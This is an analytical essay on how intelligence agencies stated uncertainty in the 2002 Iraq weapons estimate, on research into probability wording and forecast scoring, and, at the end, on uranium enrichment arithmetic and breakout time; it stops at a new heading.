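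Suppose each step is 80 percent likely to be right if the earlier steps are right. The chance that the first two are both right is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent, and it falls to 51 percent for three steps and 41 percent for all four. An analyst who treats each step as settled before moving to the next will report the last one at 80 percent. On the current American scale, 80 percent is on the border between "likely" and "very likely", and 41 percent is "unlikely".

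Iraq could have been making chemical weapons even if the tankers were carrying water, so the chance that production had not restarted is lower than the 59 percent chance that a step in the chain is wrong. If there is a 20 percent chance that production had restarted when a step is wrong, the total chance that it had restarted is 0.41 + 0.59 × 0.20, or 53 percent. The analyst therefore has to judge both how strong the chain is and how plausible the conclusion would be without it.

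In Iraq the first link was wrong. The ISG inspected the two sites where the signs had looked strongest and found no chemical weapons. The agency that interprets satellite imagery reexamined one of them and concluded that it had been seeing ordinary maintenance and supply work. Activity may also have appeared to increase because the United States began photographing suspect sites and ammunition depots much more often in March 2002, which not all the analysts knew. If a tanker is at a depot one day in ten, ten photographs taken on different days will show it about once and thirty will show it about three times, although nothing at the depot has changed.

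Analysts also layered judgments about one type of weapon on judgments about another. Some chemical warfare (CW) analysts had doubted that Iraq had large stocks, but reports that it was hiding a biological warfare (BW) programme eased their doubts. One CIA analyst told the commission that "much of the CW confidence was built on the BW confidence".

### Curveball

Analysts' confidence about Iraq's biological weapons came almost entirely from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball. He told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile plants. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the DIA circulated nearly 100 reports from him. It did not try to check whether he was reliable, and the foreign service would not let the Americans question him.

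The agencies' wording hardened while Curveball remained the main source:

- In December 2000 they wrote that "credible reporting from a single source suggests" that Iraq had produced biological agents, and added that they could not confirm it.
- In October 2001 CIA weapons analysts judged that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents.
- In September 2002 the CIA's director, George Tenet, told senators that "we know" Iraq had developed mobile production units.

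In the NIE, the agencies attributed their claim about mobile plants to multiple sources. Three people besides Curveball had mentioned the plants, but each had supplied only one report. The DIA had declared one of the three a fabricator in May 2002 but failed to withdraw his report, so it went into the estimate. The drafters called Curveball "credible", apparently meaning only that his descriptions were technically plausible, which few readers would have guessed.

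Satellite photographs showed a wall across the route that Curveball's trailers supposedly took, but analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary structure to deceive the satellites. In late 2002 a representative of the foreign intelligence service told a CIA division chief that Curveball might be making things up. The division chief says he passed this on to his superiors, including Tenet's deputy, who does not remember it. Nobody warned Secretary of State Colin Powell, who used Curveball's story at the United Nations on 5 February 2003.

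Travel records later showed that Curveball had been outside Iraq when he claimed to have witnessed a fatal accident at a biological plant. The CIA withdrew his reports in May 2004. The two trailers that troops had captured were almost certainly for making hydrogen, though CIA analysts had at first identified them as probable mobile biological plants.

### The drones

Before the Gulf War, Iraq had tried to convert a jet fighter into a pilotless aircraft for spraying biological agents. Analysts thought that a later project with a jet trainer was its successor, and that a new family of small drones had replaced the trainer. They therefore inferred that the small drones were also meant to spray biological agents. Only one human source had reported that purpose directly. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented, arguing that the new drone's small size suggested it was meant for reconnaissance,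 although any such aircraft could carry biological agents.

The agencies also wrote that the drones could threaten the United States if Iraq brought them close enough. Their evidence that Iraq might want to do this was a purchasing agent's attempt to buy mapping software covering the 50 states. The agent claimed he had included it in an order for autopilots without quite understanding what it was. A CIA analyst thought he was lying until finding that an earlier version of the seller's website had offered the items as the agent described. Several CIA analysts then wanted to soften the estimate's phrase "strongly suggests", but their concerns reached Tenet only after the agencies' meeting to approve the text, and he left the phrase in. The CIA backed away from the claim over the following months, but President Bush had already repeated it in a speech on 7 October.

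### The aluminium tubes

The nuclear judgment depended mostly on aluminium tubes. In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of a high-strength alloy, 7075-T6, and they obtained samples when a shipment was seized abroad. Iraq wanted over 100,000 tubes, according to Albright (2003).

The CIA believed that the tubes were rotors for gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed to separate the kind of uranium needed for a bomb. It argued that the alloy, dimensions, price and fine manufacturing tolerances went far beyond what a rocket would need. The tubes were also close in size to the rotors in some old centrifuge designs, and Iraq had built centrifuges with aluminium rotors before. The Army's experts on conventional weapons supported the CIA, judging that the tubes were poor material for rockets.

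The Department of Energy, which employs the government's centrifuge experts, thought that the tubes were for Iraq's 81 mm artillery rocket. Its case was stronger on nearly every point:

- **Fit.** The tubes had the same alloy, diameter and wall thickness as those in the rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The Energy Department had published the dimensions in August 2001, but the Army's two main rocket analysts said they had not seen them.
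- **Performance.** The tubes were too narrow and too thick to make good rotors. A centrifuge that Iraq had built with German help before 1991 could separate four or five times as much uranium. With the new tubes, Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 machines to produce enough for one bomb a year.
- **Tolerances.** They did look excessive for a rocket, but they were looser than Iraq had used for its earlier centrifuges. Iraq would also have had to rework the tubes to turn them into rotors, which would have wasted the precision it was paying for.
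- **Price.** Iraq was paying up to $17.50 a tube, which the agencies described as high. An American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for a tube without the tight tolerances.

All the agencies agreed that the tubes *could* be used in centrifuges, and the CIA told senior officials this. But that was weak evidence of a nuclear programme, because Iraq's ordinary rocket tubes could have been used in centrifuges too. The tubes exactly matched those of an existing rocket, which suggests that Iraq wanted them for rockets, since the match would otherwise be a strange coincidence.

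Iraq had copied its rocket from an Italian one, the Medusa, and in 2002 a CIA officer suggested obtaining the Italian specifications, which would have let the agency check the match for itself. The agency rejected the idea in early September because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, CIA and Army analysts called this a cover story. As with Team B's argument about Soviet non-acoustic anti-submarine systems, little remaining evidence could have counted against the centrifuge theory.

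The ISG concluded that the rocket programme best explained the tubes. Some details did not fit this explanation well, since just before the war Iraq was accepting cruder tubes of its own for the same rockets. The investigators attributed the demand for fine tolerances largely to engineers who feared their boss and hoped that tighter specifications would make the rockets more accurate.

### Where the dissents were printed

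In the key judgments, most agencies called Iraq's attempts to obtain the tubes and other equipment "compelling evidence" that it was rebuilding its programme. The Energy Department's disagreement followed immediately, in a single bracketed sentence. The department accepted that Iraq was rebuilding the programme but thought the tubes were probably not part of it.

This position was odd because, without the tubes, little evidence remained that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The department relied partly on reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa, which no other agency gave much weight. Its analyst told the commission that nobody had put pressure on the department, but also that it "didn't want to come out before the war and say [Iraq] wasn't reconstituting". The majority therefore included the agency that best understood centrifuges, even though that agency rejected the main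 evidence that Iraq was building them. The agencies had agreed on a sentence without agreeing on the reasons for it, as Kent's board had in 1951.

The State Department's intelligence bureau, known as INR, was the only agency to reject the main nuclear judgment. It thought Iraq was making at least a limited effort to acquire nuclear-related capabilities, but that the evidence was "inadequate" to show a comprehensive programme. It also refused to guess a date for the first bomb. The agencies printed this dissent at the end of the key judgments, with a pointer to it near the top. INR's opinion that the claims about Iraq seeking uranium in Africa were "highly dubious" was harder to find, because it was in an annex on page 84, 60 pages after the claims themselves.

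### From the estimate to the speeches

A few days after finishing the NIE, the CIA released an unclassified paper, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002). The classified text began "We judge that Iraq has continued its weapons of mass destruction (WMD) programs". The public version omitted "We judge that", which turned a judgment into a statement of fact. The agencies had also written "We lack specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's WMD programs", but at that point the public paper stated only that Baghdad was hiding large portions of its efforts. The Parliament of Australia's appendix *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* underlines the omitted words.

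The public paper mentioned that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but not that the government's own centrifuge experts were among those specialists. According to Albright, the President and senior officials widely described the tubes in their speeches as key centrifuge components.

The uranium claim changed in a similar way. The agencies wrote in the NIE that they could not confirm whether Iraq had succeeded in acquiring any uranium, and they left the subject out of the key judgments. The British government's public dossier of 24 September 2002 had said "there is intelligence that" Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. In January 2003 President Bush told Congress that the British government "has learned" this. The documents behind the American reports turned out to be crude forgeries, one of which gave the wrong weekday for a meeting.

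The White House released parts of the classified estimate in July 2003, including INR's dissent. Republican congressman King put these parts in the Congressional Record and introduced them as showing "the consensus view of our intelligence agencies" on Iraq's nuclear ambitions, even though they included the dissent (King 2003).

### The British dossier

In March 2002 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which writes the government's agreed assessments, described its intelligence on Iraqi weapons as "sporadic and patchy". Prime Minister Tony Blair wrote in his foreword to the September dossier that the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Saddam Hussein was still producing chemical and biological weapons.

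Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, led a review that reported in July 2004. He found that the dossier went to the outer limits of the available intelligence but not beyond them. He said its serious weakness was that it did not make the committee's warnings about how thin the intelligence was clear enough, which left readers thinking the case was firmer than it was. He also criticised the claim that Iraq could use some weapons within 45 minutes of an order, because the dossier did not explain that this probably referred to short-range battlefield weapons.

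The British were more careful about the aluminium tubes than the majority of American agencies. The Joint Intelligence Committee noted that no definitive intelligence linked the tubes to a nuclear programme, and the British government's dossier kept that caveat. The Butler review judged the claim that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa to be well founded, because it did not depend on the forged documents. The Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991.

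### The inquiries and the 2004 law

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published its report in July 2004. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq 'Failures' Condemned* reports that the committee worked for a year, drew on more than 200 witnesses, and approved the report unanimously, with nine Republicans and eight Democrats in favour. Kerr (2004), in *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, quotes the main finding, that the estimate's judgments "either overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying intelligence reporting". The committee blamed a shared presumption that Iraq had active programmes, which it called "group think". It found that the agencies had not used their own procedures for challenging assumptions and had not properly explained their uncertainty to policymakers.

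The WMD Commission largely agreed. It thought the original suspicion of Iraq was reasonable, but found that it had grown so strong that analysts required proof that Iraq did not have weapons. The commission objected more to the agencies' failure to admit how little they knew than to their mistake.

The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the judgments, but the Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argues that the shift between earlier assessments and the October estimate suggests undue influence but does not prove it. The timing partly supports both views. The biological estimates began to rise in 2000 and the argument about the tubes started in spring 2001, before a war was in prospect. However, the agencies raised the chemical estimate during 2002, based on the presence of some lorries.

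Congress had acted before the commission reported. Under the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of December 2004, the new Director of National Intelligence must appoint someone to check finished analysis who had no part in writing it. The reviewer asks whether analysts have properly:

- described the quality and reliability of their sources;
- expressed their uncertainty or confidence;
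- separated the intelligence from their own assumptions and judgments;
- included alternative analyses where appropriate.

The Act also requires a process for producing alternative analyses and provides for the ombuds. Directive 203 turned these duties into working rules. The first of these rules would have required an estimate like the one from 2002 to disclose that its biological judgments came mainly from one man the agencies could not question.

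### Would better methods have changed the answer?

In a 2006 reply to the inquiries, the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that investigators had inferred a bad process from a bad result. He agreed that the analysts had made real mistakes, but thought that better methods would have made them less certain without leading them to the opposite conclusion. Saddam had used chemical weapons, lied about them and obstructed inspectors, even though this did his country great harm. Any sensible analyst in 2002 would have found it far-fetched that he had secretly destroyed his weapons and was bluffing.

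The commission concedes much of this, writing that a serious study of Saddam's position would probably still have concluded that he had kept his programmes. According to the ISG, only a few people knew of his decision to destroy the stocks. He wanted sanctions lifted but was also afraid to let Iran see how weak he was. Applied to the layering example, Jervis's point is that the conclusion was plausible even if the chain of inferences failed.

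His argument is stronger for the general claim that Iraq had some forbidden weapons than for the specific claims that made the 2002 estimate alarming. An even-handed comparison would have favoured the view that the tubes were for rockets, and INR had read the same nuclear evidence and had not concluded that Iraq had a comprehensive programme. Without the evidence from Curveball and the tankers, the agencies would have had little reason to change their earlier view that Iraq could resume production and might have up to 100 tonnes of chemical agent left.

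Lower confidence could also have mattered because inspectors returned to Iraq in the autumn of 2002 and could learn more. Before the invasion, the International Atomic Energy Agency examined the tubes and concluded that they were probably for rockets.

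## Experiments on how probability is stated and read

The American law of 2004 required the intelligence agencies to express their uncertainty properly but did not specify how. Researchers have tested how people understand probability words, and have scored large numbers of forecasts against what happened. Most of the scored forecasts are about events, such as whether a president will lose power. There is much less evidence on estimates of quantities, such as how many missiles a country has, and most capability estimates are of this kind.

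### How people read the words

In 1961 President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to assess a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. According to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017), the Chiefs privately put the chance of toppling Fidel Castro at about 30 percent, but told the president in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote this thought readers would take it to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable.

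National estimates used a small set of probability words. Kesselman (2008), in *Verbal probability expressions in national intelligence estimates*, searched the key judgments of NIEs from the 1950s to the 2000s for 50 such words. Sources and Methods' *Saying One Thing And Doing Another* (2008), a blog post on her thesis, gives the sample as 120 estimates, 20 from each decade. The most common word was "will", which analysts used as a prediction 717 times, or about six times per estimate. Of the nine terms the National Intelligence Council had approved by 2008, they used only "probably" and "likely" often. "Will" expresses certainty, but the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, said in 2008 that "we cannot claim certainty for our judgments". A count of words can't show how many of the 717 predictions deserved that certainty.

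A printed scale is meant to fix the meaning of each probability phrase by giving it a numerical range. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, tested whether intelligence analysts already use the phrases to mean those ranges. Thirty-four Canadian analysts rated how well each of eleven probabilities, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten, could substitute for a given phrase. This method, which Wallsten, Budescu and others developed in the 1980s, produces a curve for each phrase that peaks at the best-fitting probability. Twenty-seven British analysts did a similar task.

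| Phrase | Official American range | Average peak, Canadian analysts | Average peak, British analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 1–5% | 23% | 17% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 19% | 18% (for "highly unlikely") |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 31% | 28% |
| Even chance | 45–55% | 48% | 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 69% | 74% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 83% | 83% |
| Almost certainly | 95–99% | 84% | 89% |

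The averages fit the official scale well in the middle and badly at the ends. Canadian analysts on average placed "remote chance" slightly above "very unlikely" and hardly distinguished "very likely" from "almost certainly". Analysts also disagreed a lot with one another. The standard deviation for "remote chance" was 31 points among the Canadians, so a few very high answers probably pulled the average up. The British analysts' readings fell inside the American ranges 53 percent of the time and inside those of Britain's Defence Intelligence 56 percent of the time.

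Readers often misjudge the probability a phrase is meant to convey, even when they can look up its definition. In a second study, Ho and colleagues used answers from British and Australian members of the public who had read eight sentences from a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). While answering, the readers could consult the panel's table, which defines "very likely" as a chance above 90 percent and "very unlikely" as below 10 percent. Only 27 percent of the British readers' best estimates, and 25 percent of the Australians', fell within the panel's ranges. Each phrase had roughly 160 to 220 readers in each country.

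Ho and colleagues then built new scales from how American readers understood the words. Between 41 and 50 percent of the British and Australian estimates fell within the new ranges. For the intelligence phrases, the best scale derived from the Canadian answers captured 79 percent of the British analysts' readings. None of these readers had seen the new scales, so the gain came entirely from moving the ranges to where people already put the words. An agency can move the ranges only so far, because it still needs a phrase for a 2 percent chance.

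The other remedy is to print the number in the sentence, as in "very likely (80–95 percent)". Budescu and colleagues tested this in 24 countries with the same climate sentences. They reported in 2014 that readers came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence included the numbers than when they had only the separate table. Readers can still misunderstand numbers, since some take "60 percent" to mean "at least 60" and others "about 60". How people read both words and numbers also depends partly on what they want to believe.

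### Scoring ten forecasts

A forecast that gives a numerical probability can be scored. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose an analyst makes ten forecasts about the Blanks. She gives five events an 80 percent chance, and four of them happen. She gives the other five a 20 percent chance, and one happens. Eight of her forecasts were on the right side of 50 percent, and each has a squared error of 0.2², or 0.04. The other two each have a squared error of 0.8², or 0.64. The squared errors total 1.60, and dividing by the ten forecasts gives a Brier score of 0.16.

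Three colleagues forecast the same events with different degrees of boldness:

| Probability given to the first five events and the last five | On the right side of 50% | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 8 of 10 | 0.16 |
| 100% and 0% | 8 of 10 | 0.20 |
| 60% and 40% | 8 of 10 | 0.20 |
| 50% for all ten | none | 0.25 |

The second analyst is overconfident and the third is underconfident, and in this example both faults carry the same penalty. Counting hits would not have distinguished either of them from the first analyst. The fourth gave all ten events a 50 percent chance and half of them happened, so she is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts are useless because they don't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

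Calibration is therefore only one component of the score. Another is discrimination, which measures how well the forecaster separates events that happen from events that don't. The full formula is

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error.

Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen, and is 0.25 when half of them do. The first analyst's two groups of events happened at rates of 0.8 and 0.2, each 0.3 from the overall rate of 0.5, so her discrimination is 0.3², or 0.09. Her calibration error is zero, so her score is 0.25 − 0.09 + 0, or 0.16.

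The Brier score also removes the incentive to hide doubt that Friedman and Zeckhauser found in cruder scoring. An analyst who thinks an event is 60 percent likely and says so expects a score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36, or 0.24. If she says the event is certain, she expects a worse score of 0.40.

### Cautious analysts and overconfident officials

The best-known test of real intelligence forecasts found them surprisingly accurate. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts had written between March 2005 and December 2011, mostly on the Middle East and Africa. In the internal version of their reports, the analysts gave each forecast a numerical probability, chosen from nine values ranging from 0/10 to 10/10, and they removed these numbers before the reports went out. Two outside experts later determined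 what had happened. They agreed on 90 percent of a set of 50 forecasts that both had judged.

The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.074, made up of 0.240 for uncertainty, minus 0.182 for discrimination, plus 0.016 for calibration error. They were on the correct side of 50 percent 94 percent of the time. Their main fault was underconfidence, which was greater for questions that were harder or mattered more to policy. Mandel and Barnes attribute this to a professional norm of caution, since analysts have to defend their judgments to sceptical managers and readers.

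Underconfidence of this kind is easy to correct afterwards. When each 75 percent was changed to 90, each 90 to 100, and the low values to match, the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. Mandel and Barnes warn other agencies not to copy the correction without first studying their own forecasts. Also, if an agency did correct its forecasts, readers who had learned to allow for its caution would correct them again.

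The exclusion of some forecasts may have made the analysts look slightly more accurate than they were. About 16 percent of their unconditional forecasts had no number because they used words like "could" or "might", and about 20 percent of the rest were too vague for the experts to say clearly whether they had come true. When Mandel and Barnes added the forecasts with vague outcomes, using partial scores, the Brier score rose to 0.090. When they instead added the forecasts without numbers, treating each as 50 percent, it rose to 0.097, which is still good. The abstract of a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, reports the same mixture of accuracy and underconfidence in 2,013 forecasts stated in words, the ones that could be coded from a set of 3,622. It also reports that key judgments were as accurate as the rest.

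Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) found that national security officials were overconfident. It analysed 63,130 probability judgments by 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO members and partners, who were attending four staff colleges. Each judged 30 to 40 statements, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements that they rated 90 percent likely were true 57 percent of the time. Those answers have an expected Brier score of 0.57 × 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.81, or about 0.35, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50 percent. Making every judgment less certain would have improved the scores of 96 percent of the officials.

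Participants were also more likely to believe false statements than to reject true ones. Statements they rated 10 percent likely were true 32 percent of the time, an error of 22 points. The error at the high end of the scale was 33 points. Friedman links this bias to threat inflation and recommends that analysts always consider several hypotheses. Two minutes of training significantly reduced participants' overconfidence.

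The Canadian study measured forecasts that managers and often colleagues had reviewed, whereas the officials answered quickly from intuition. Analysts can also leave out what they know little about, but the officials had to judge every statement. Overconfidence in a quick survey therefore does not show that finished intelligence is overconfident, although first impressions may well influence it. The Canadian correction would have made the officials' estimates worse by turning 90 percent into certainty.

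Smaller studies of American intelligence fall between these results. Friedman cites Nicholas Miller's analysis of 199 judgments on nuclear proliferation in NIEs, which were quite overconfident at first but improved over time. He also cites Stastny and Lehner's study of 99 forecasts by American analysts, which found poor calibration overall, with overconfidence on some subjects and underconfidence on others. The proliferation judgments are the closest to capability estimates, and their early overconfidence is a reason not to assume that the Canadian result applies to capability estimates.

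### What rounding costs

Friedman and colleagues tested whether forecasters could tell a 70 percent chance from an 80 percent one. If they could not, replacing their numbers with words would lose nothing. The study used 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that the American intelligence agencies' research arm sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The 380 questions were about topics such as elections, Chinese growth and North Korean nuclear tests.

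Researchers divided the probability scale into equal steps, rounded each forecast to the middle of its step, and calculated how much worse the Brier score became. With three steps, which correspond to low, moderate and high confidence, a forecast of 95 percent becomes 83.3 percent. With two steps, which correspond to estimates that say only "we judge that", it becomes 75 percent.

| Forecasters | Seven steps of the current American scale | Three steps | Two steps |
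|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.5% worse | 5.9% worse | 15.0% worse |
| All forecasters | 0.7% worse | 11.8% worse | 31.4% worse |
| Trained groups | 0.8% worse | 17.8% worse | 48.6% worse |
| Superforecasters, the top 2% each year | 6.1% worse | 236% worse | 562% worse |

The very large figures for superforecasters can exaggerate the loss because they are average percentage changes from scores that were often close to zero. A forecaster who gives a 2 percent chance to something that doesn't happen scores 0.0004. Rounded to 16.7 percent, the lowest of three steps, the forecast scores 0.028, which is about seventy times worse but still good. The median losses were 55 percent with three steps and 142 percent with two.

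For most forecasters, rounding to the official seven-step scale loses very little accuracy, provided that writers use the scale and readers understand it. Cruder language causes serious losses. Rounding could even help people as overconfident as the staff-college officials, because it would pull their most extreme answers towards the middle.

The study provides limited evidence about capability estimates. The forecasters gave all their answers as numbers, which Friedman and colleagues later rounded, so the study did not test forecasters who answered in words. The forecasts were also made an average of only 76 days before their questions closed, while capability estimates often look five or ten years ahead.

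### Objections to numbers

Some practitioners think that even seven steps are too many. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst writes that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points, and proposes a four-category scale. The analyst, who has written and edited thousands of assessments, says that a tiny percentage used the official framework. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading intelligence textbook, similarly asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance other than greater conviction.

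The tournament partly supports them. Untrained forecasters lost only half a percent of their accuracy when their whole percentages were rounded to seven steps, so most of the fine detail in their numbers added little. But the official scale does not require five-point distinctions throughout. "Likely" covers 25 points, and only the steps for even chances and the two ends of the scale are narrow. The narrow end steps are valuable. When Friedman and colleagues instead used seven equal steps, which put 1 percent and 14 percent together, the superforecasters' average loss of accuracy rose from 6 to 40 percent. Yet the analysts whom Ho and colleagues tested read the words for the ends of the scale least accurately.

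The case for numbers is strongest when probabilities are very small or very large. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that a "remote" risk of terrorists seizing a nuclear weapon could mean one in a hundred or one in a million, which call for very different policies. They suggest rounding most probabilities to the nearest five percentage points and stating small ones more precisely. The volunteers in the tournament did something similar without being told to, with about half of their forecasts being multiples of ten and another quarter being other multiples of five.

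A more common objection to numerical probabilities is false precision: readers may treat a guess as a measurement and act too boldly on it. In 2007 the National Intelligence Council explained that it avoided numbers because they "would imply more rigor than we intend". Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this objection in survey experiments with national security professionals, published in 2017. Participants given numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky action than those given words, and more willing to wait for further information.

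The same experiments gave critics some support. When participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially the poorest estimators. Friedman did not find this in the later, much larger survey, where a random subset of answers used terms such as "likely" and showed about the same bias as the numerical answers. If numbers do increase overconfidence, brief training seems a better response than vague words, because it makes the judgment more accurate.

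### Likelihood and confidence in practice

Friedman and Zeckhauser respond to the charge of false precision by proposing that estimates give the probability as a number and separately state how good the evidence is. They illustrate this with the 2007 estimate on Iran, which judged Iran "unlikely" to produce enough uranium for a weapon by a certain date. "Unlikely" could mean a 10 percent chance or a 40 percent chance, and either judgment could be based on speculation or on reliable technical information. A government might act on one of these four judgments and wait for better intelligence on another, but it cannot tell from the wording which one the agencies made.

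The Iran estimate had a page explaining the difference between likelihood and confidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser nevertheless found 19 places in its key judgments that used "confidence" to express probability, and none that gave both a probability and a confidence level for the same judgment. The agencies were still doing this ten years later. Their 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the American election printed the seven-step scale but, as Friedman and colleagues note, used none of its terms in the key judgments. The CIA and FBI had "high confidence" that President Putin wanted to help Donald Trump win, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". A reader who takes confidence levels as probabilities has only three steps: low, moderate and high. With three steps, the tournament forecasters' estimates were about 12 percent less accurate.

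The National Intelligence University paper that ODNI released in 2024 criticizes Directive 203 for leaving confidence levels undefined and traces how they became so unclear. In the 1950s and 1960s, confidence often meant a margin of error around an estimated number. A 1953 memorandum on Soviet production statistics, for example, proposed "recasting each estimate to reflect the relative degree of confidence in that particular figure". Over the following decades, the agencies used the word only occasionally, mainly about their sources or key judgments. It became common in the early 2000s, but without clear criteria.

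After important readers complained, a senior official ordered analysts in 2013 to put likelihood and confidence in separate statements, and the 2015 version of the directive adopted the rule. Agencies were still issuing new guidance in December 2018. The university's researchers noticed that analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default, and concluded that years of revision had failed to show that confidence levels give accurate insight into uncertainty. They asked readers whether they would prefer to improve the guidance, rebuild the concept, replace it or do nothing.

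If confidence measures how firmly the evidence supports a probability, high-confidence probabilities should change less than low-confidence ones when new evidence arrives. An agency that recorded its probabilities could test this within a few years. If both groups changed equally, readers would learn nothing from the confidence labels.

### Ranges for quantities

Most of these findings do not apply directly to a count of missiles. For a single yes-or-no event, a chance equally likely to be anywhere from 45 to 55 percent is equivalent to a 50 percent chance, so Friedman and colleagues could replace a range of probabilities with its midpoint. They warn that this is wrong for quantities, where a planner needs the whole range.

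Wark noted in his CIA survey that intelligence writing also uses imprecise expressions of quantity, such as "few" and "several". Readers are likely to disagree about what these mean, as they do about "remote chance".

Psychologists have studied numerical ranges, though mainly with people who don't work in intelligence. In an experiment that Alpert and Raiffa published in 1982, students tried to give ranges with a 98 percent chance of containing the true value, but more than 40 percent of the true values fell outside them. Wohlstetter's finding that Soviet forces usually exceeded the Secretary of Defense's ranges is consistent with this. But the Secretary never said how likely the true number was to fall within those ranges, so nobody can say exactly how overconfident his ranges were.

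One way to score an estimate of a quantity is to turn it into several yes-or-no statements. Suppose analysts give a 90 percent chance that the Blanks have more than 80 missiles, a 50 percent chance of more than 120 and a 10 percent chance of more than 200. If the true number is 150, the first two statements are true and the third is false. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.01, which average to a Brier score of 0.09. The staff-college question about NATO's defence spending has this form. Like many capability estimates, it asks about a quantity that already exists. Friedman found similar overconfidence about present facts and future events.

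Statisticians also have a score for ranges, in which lower is better. For an 80 percent range, the score is the width of the range plus ten points for every missile by which the true number falls outside it. A range of 80 to 200 scores 120 if the true number is 150 and 420 if it is 230. A narrower range of 110 to 130 does worse in both cases, scoring 220 and 1,020, but it would score only 20 if the true number were 120. With a penalty of ten, analysts can expect the best score when they report the range they actually believe. Raising the top of the range by one missile always adds one point, and it removes ten points whenever the true number is higher. An analyst therefore does best by raising the top until the chance of a higher number falls to one in ten, which is where the top of an 80 percent range belongs.

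Such scores need many independent cases, and successive estimates of one country's forces are not independent. Even with ten independent cases, a perfectly calibrated analyst who gives 80 percent ranges has about a one in eight chance of missing four or more of the true values.

Statements of production capacity are even harder to score because they are conditional. Mandel and Barnes collected 3,881 judgments and left out of the scoring the 15 percent that had the form "if X happens, then Y is likely". If the Blanks could build 240 missiles in two years but never order them, nobody will find out whether the figure was right. The same is true of the 500 missiles that American analysts thought the Soviet Union could field by 1961.

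## Nuclear programmes of Iran and China

Every nuclear weapon contains plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and a country needs large plants and usually years of work to make either. Analysts who know how much of this fissile material a country has can calculate how many weapons it could build. But they can infer little from that amount about how many weapons it has built or what its leaders have decided.

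| | Iran | China |
|---|---|---|
| Fissile material held | Inspectors measured it until June 2025 | Outsiders estimate it from the history of the plants |
| Weapons the material would allow | Arithmetic, from an assumed amount per weapon | The same arithmetic |
| Weapons built | None known | The Pentagon estimates a total; satellites show silos but not warheads |
| Decision to build | Intelligence on a few leaders | Mostly inferred from construction |

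### Enrichment and breakout time

Natural uranium contains 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Almost all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment plants turn uranium into a gas and spin it in centrifuges, which separate out the slightly lighter uranium-235 a little at a time. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, while weapon designers want about 90 percent.

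A country that has enriched uranium to 60 percent has already done nearly all the work needed to reach 90 percent, although the percentages make the remaining step look larger. For every 100 atoms of uranium-235, natural uranium has about 14,000 atoms of uranium-238. At 60 percent enrichment only 67 of those are left, and at 90 percent only 11.

Engineers measure the work in separative work units (SWU). If a plant turns F kg of feed into P kg of product and T kg of waste, the work is

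SWU = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x))

and p, t and f are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, waste and feed. A weapon with 25 kg of uranium-235 needs 27.8 kg of uranium at 90 percent. The table shows what it takes to make that much in an imaginary plant with 1,000 centrifuges, each doing 5 SWU a year. The waste is assumed to contain 0.3, 1, 5 and 20 percent uranium-235 in the four rows.

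| Starting material | Uranium needed | Work needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, 0.7% | 6,060 kg | 5,360 SWU | 13 months |
| 5% | 620 kg | 1,070 SWU | 11 weeks |
| 20% | 157 kg | 260 SWU | 19 days |
| 60% | 49 kg | 62 SWU | 4 to 5 days |

The last column is the breakout time, the time a country needs to make enough material for one weapon. It excludes any delay in rearranging the centrifuges and all the later steps, such as turning the gas into metal, shaping the metal and building a device that works.

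Journalists have confused breakout time with the time needed to build a bomb. In an older article, the news agency JNS took a think tank's "worst-case" breakout estimate of one month to mean that Iran might be within a month of its first nuclear weapon. In 2026, Israel National News' *US report* made the opposite mistake and described an American estimate of nine months to a year for building a bomb as the breakout time.

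### Ten possible weapons

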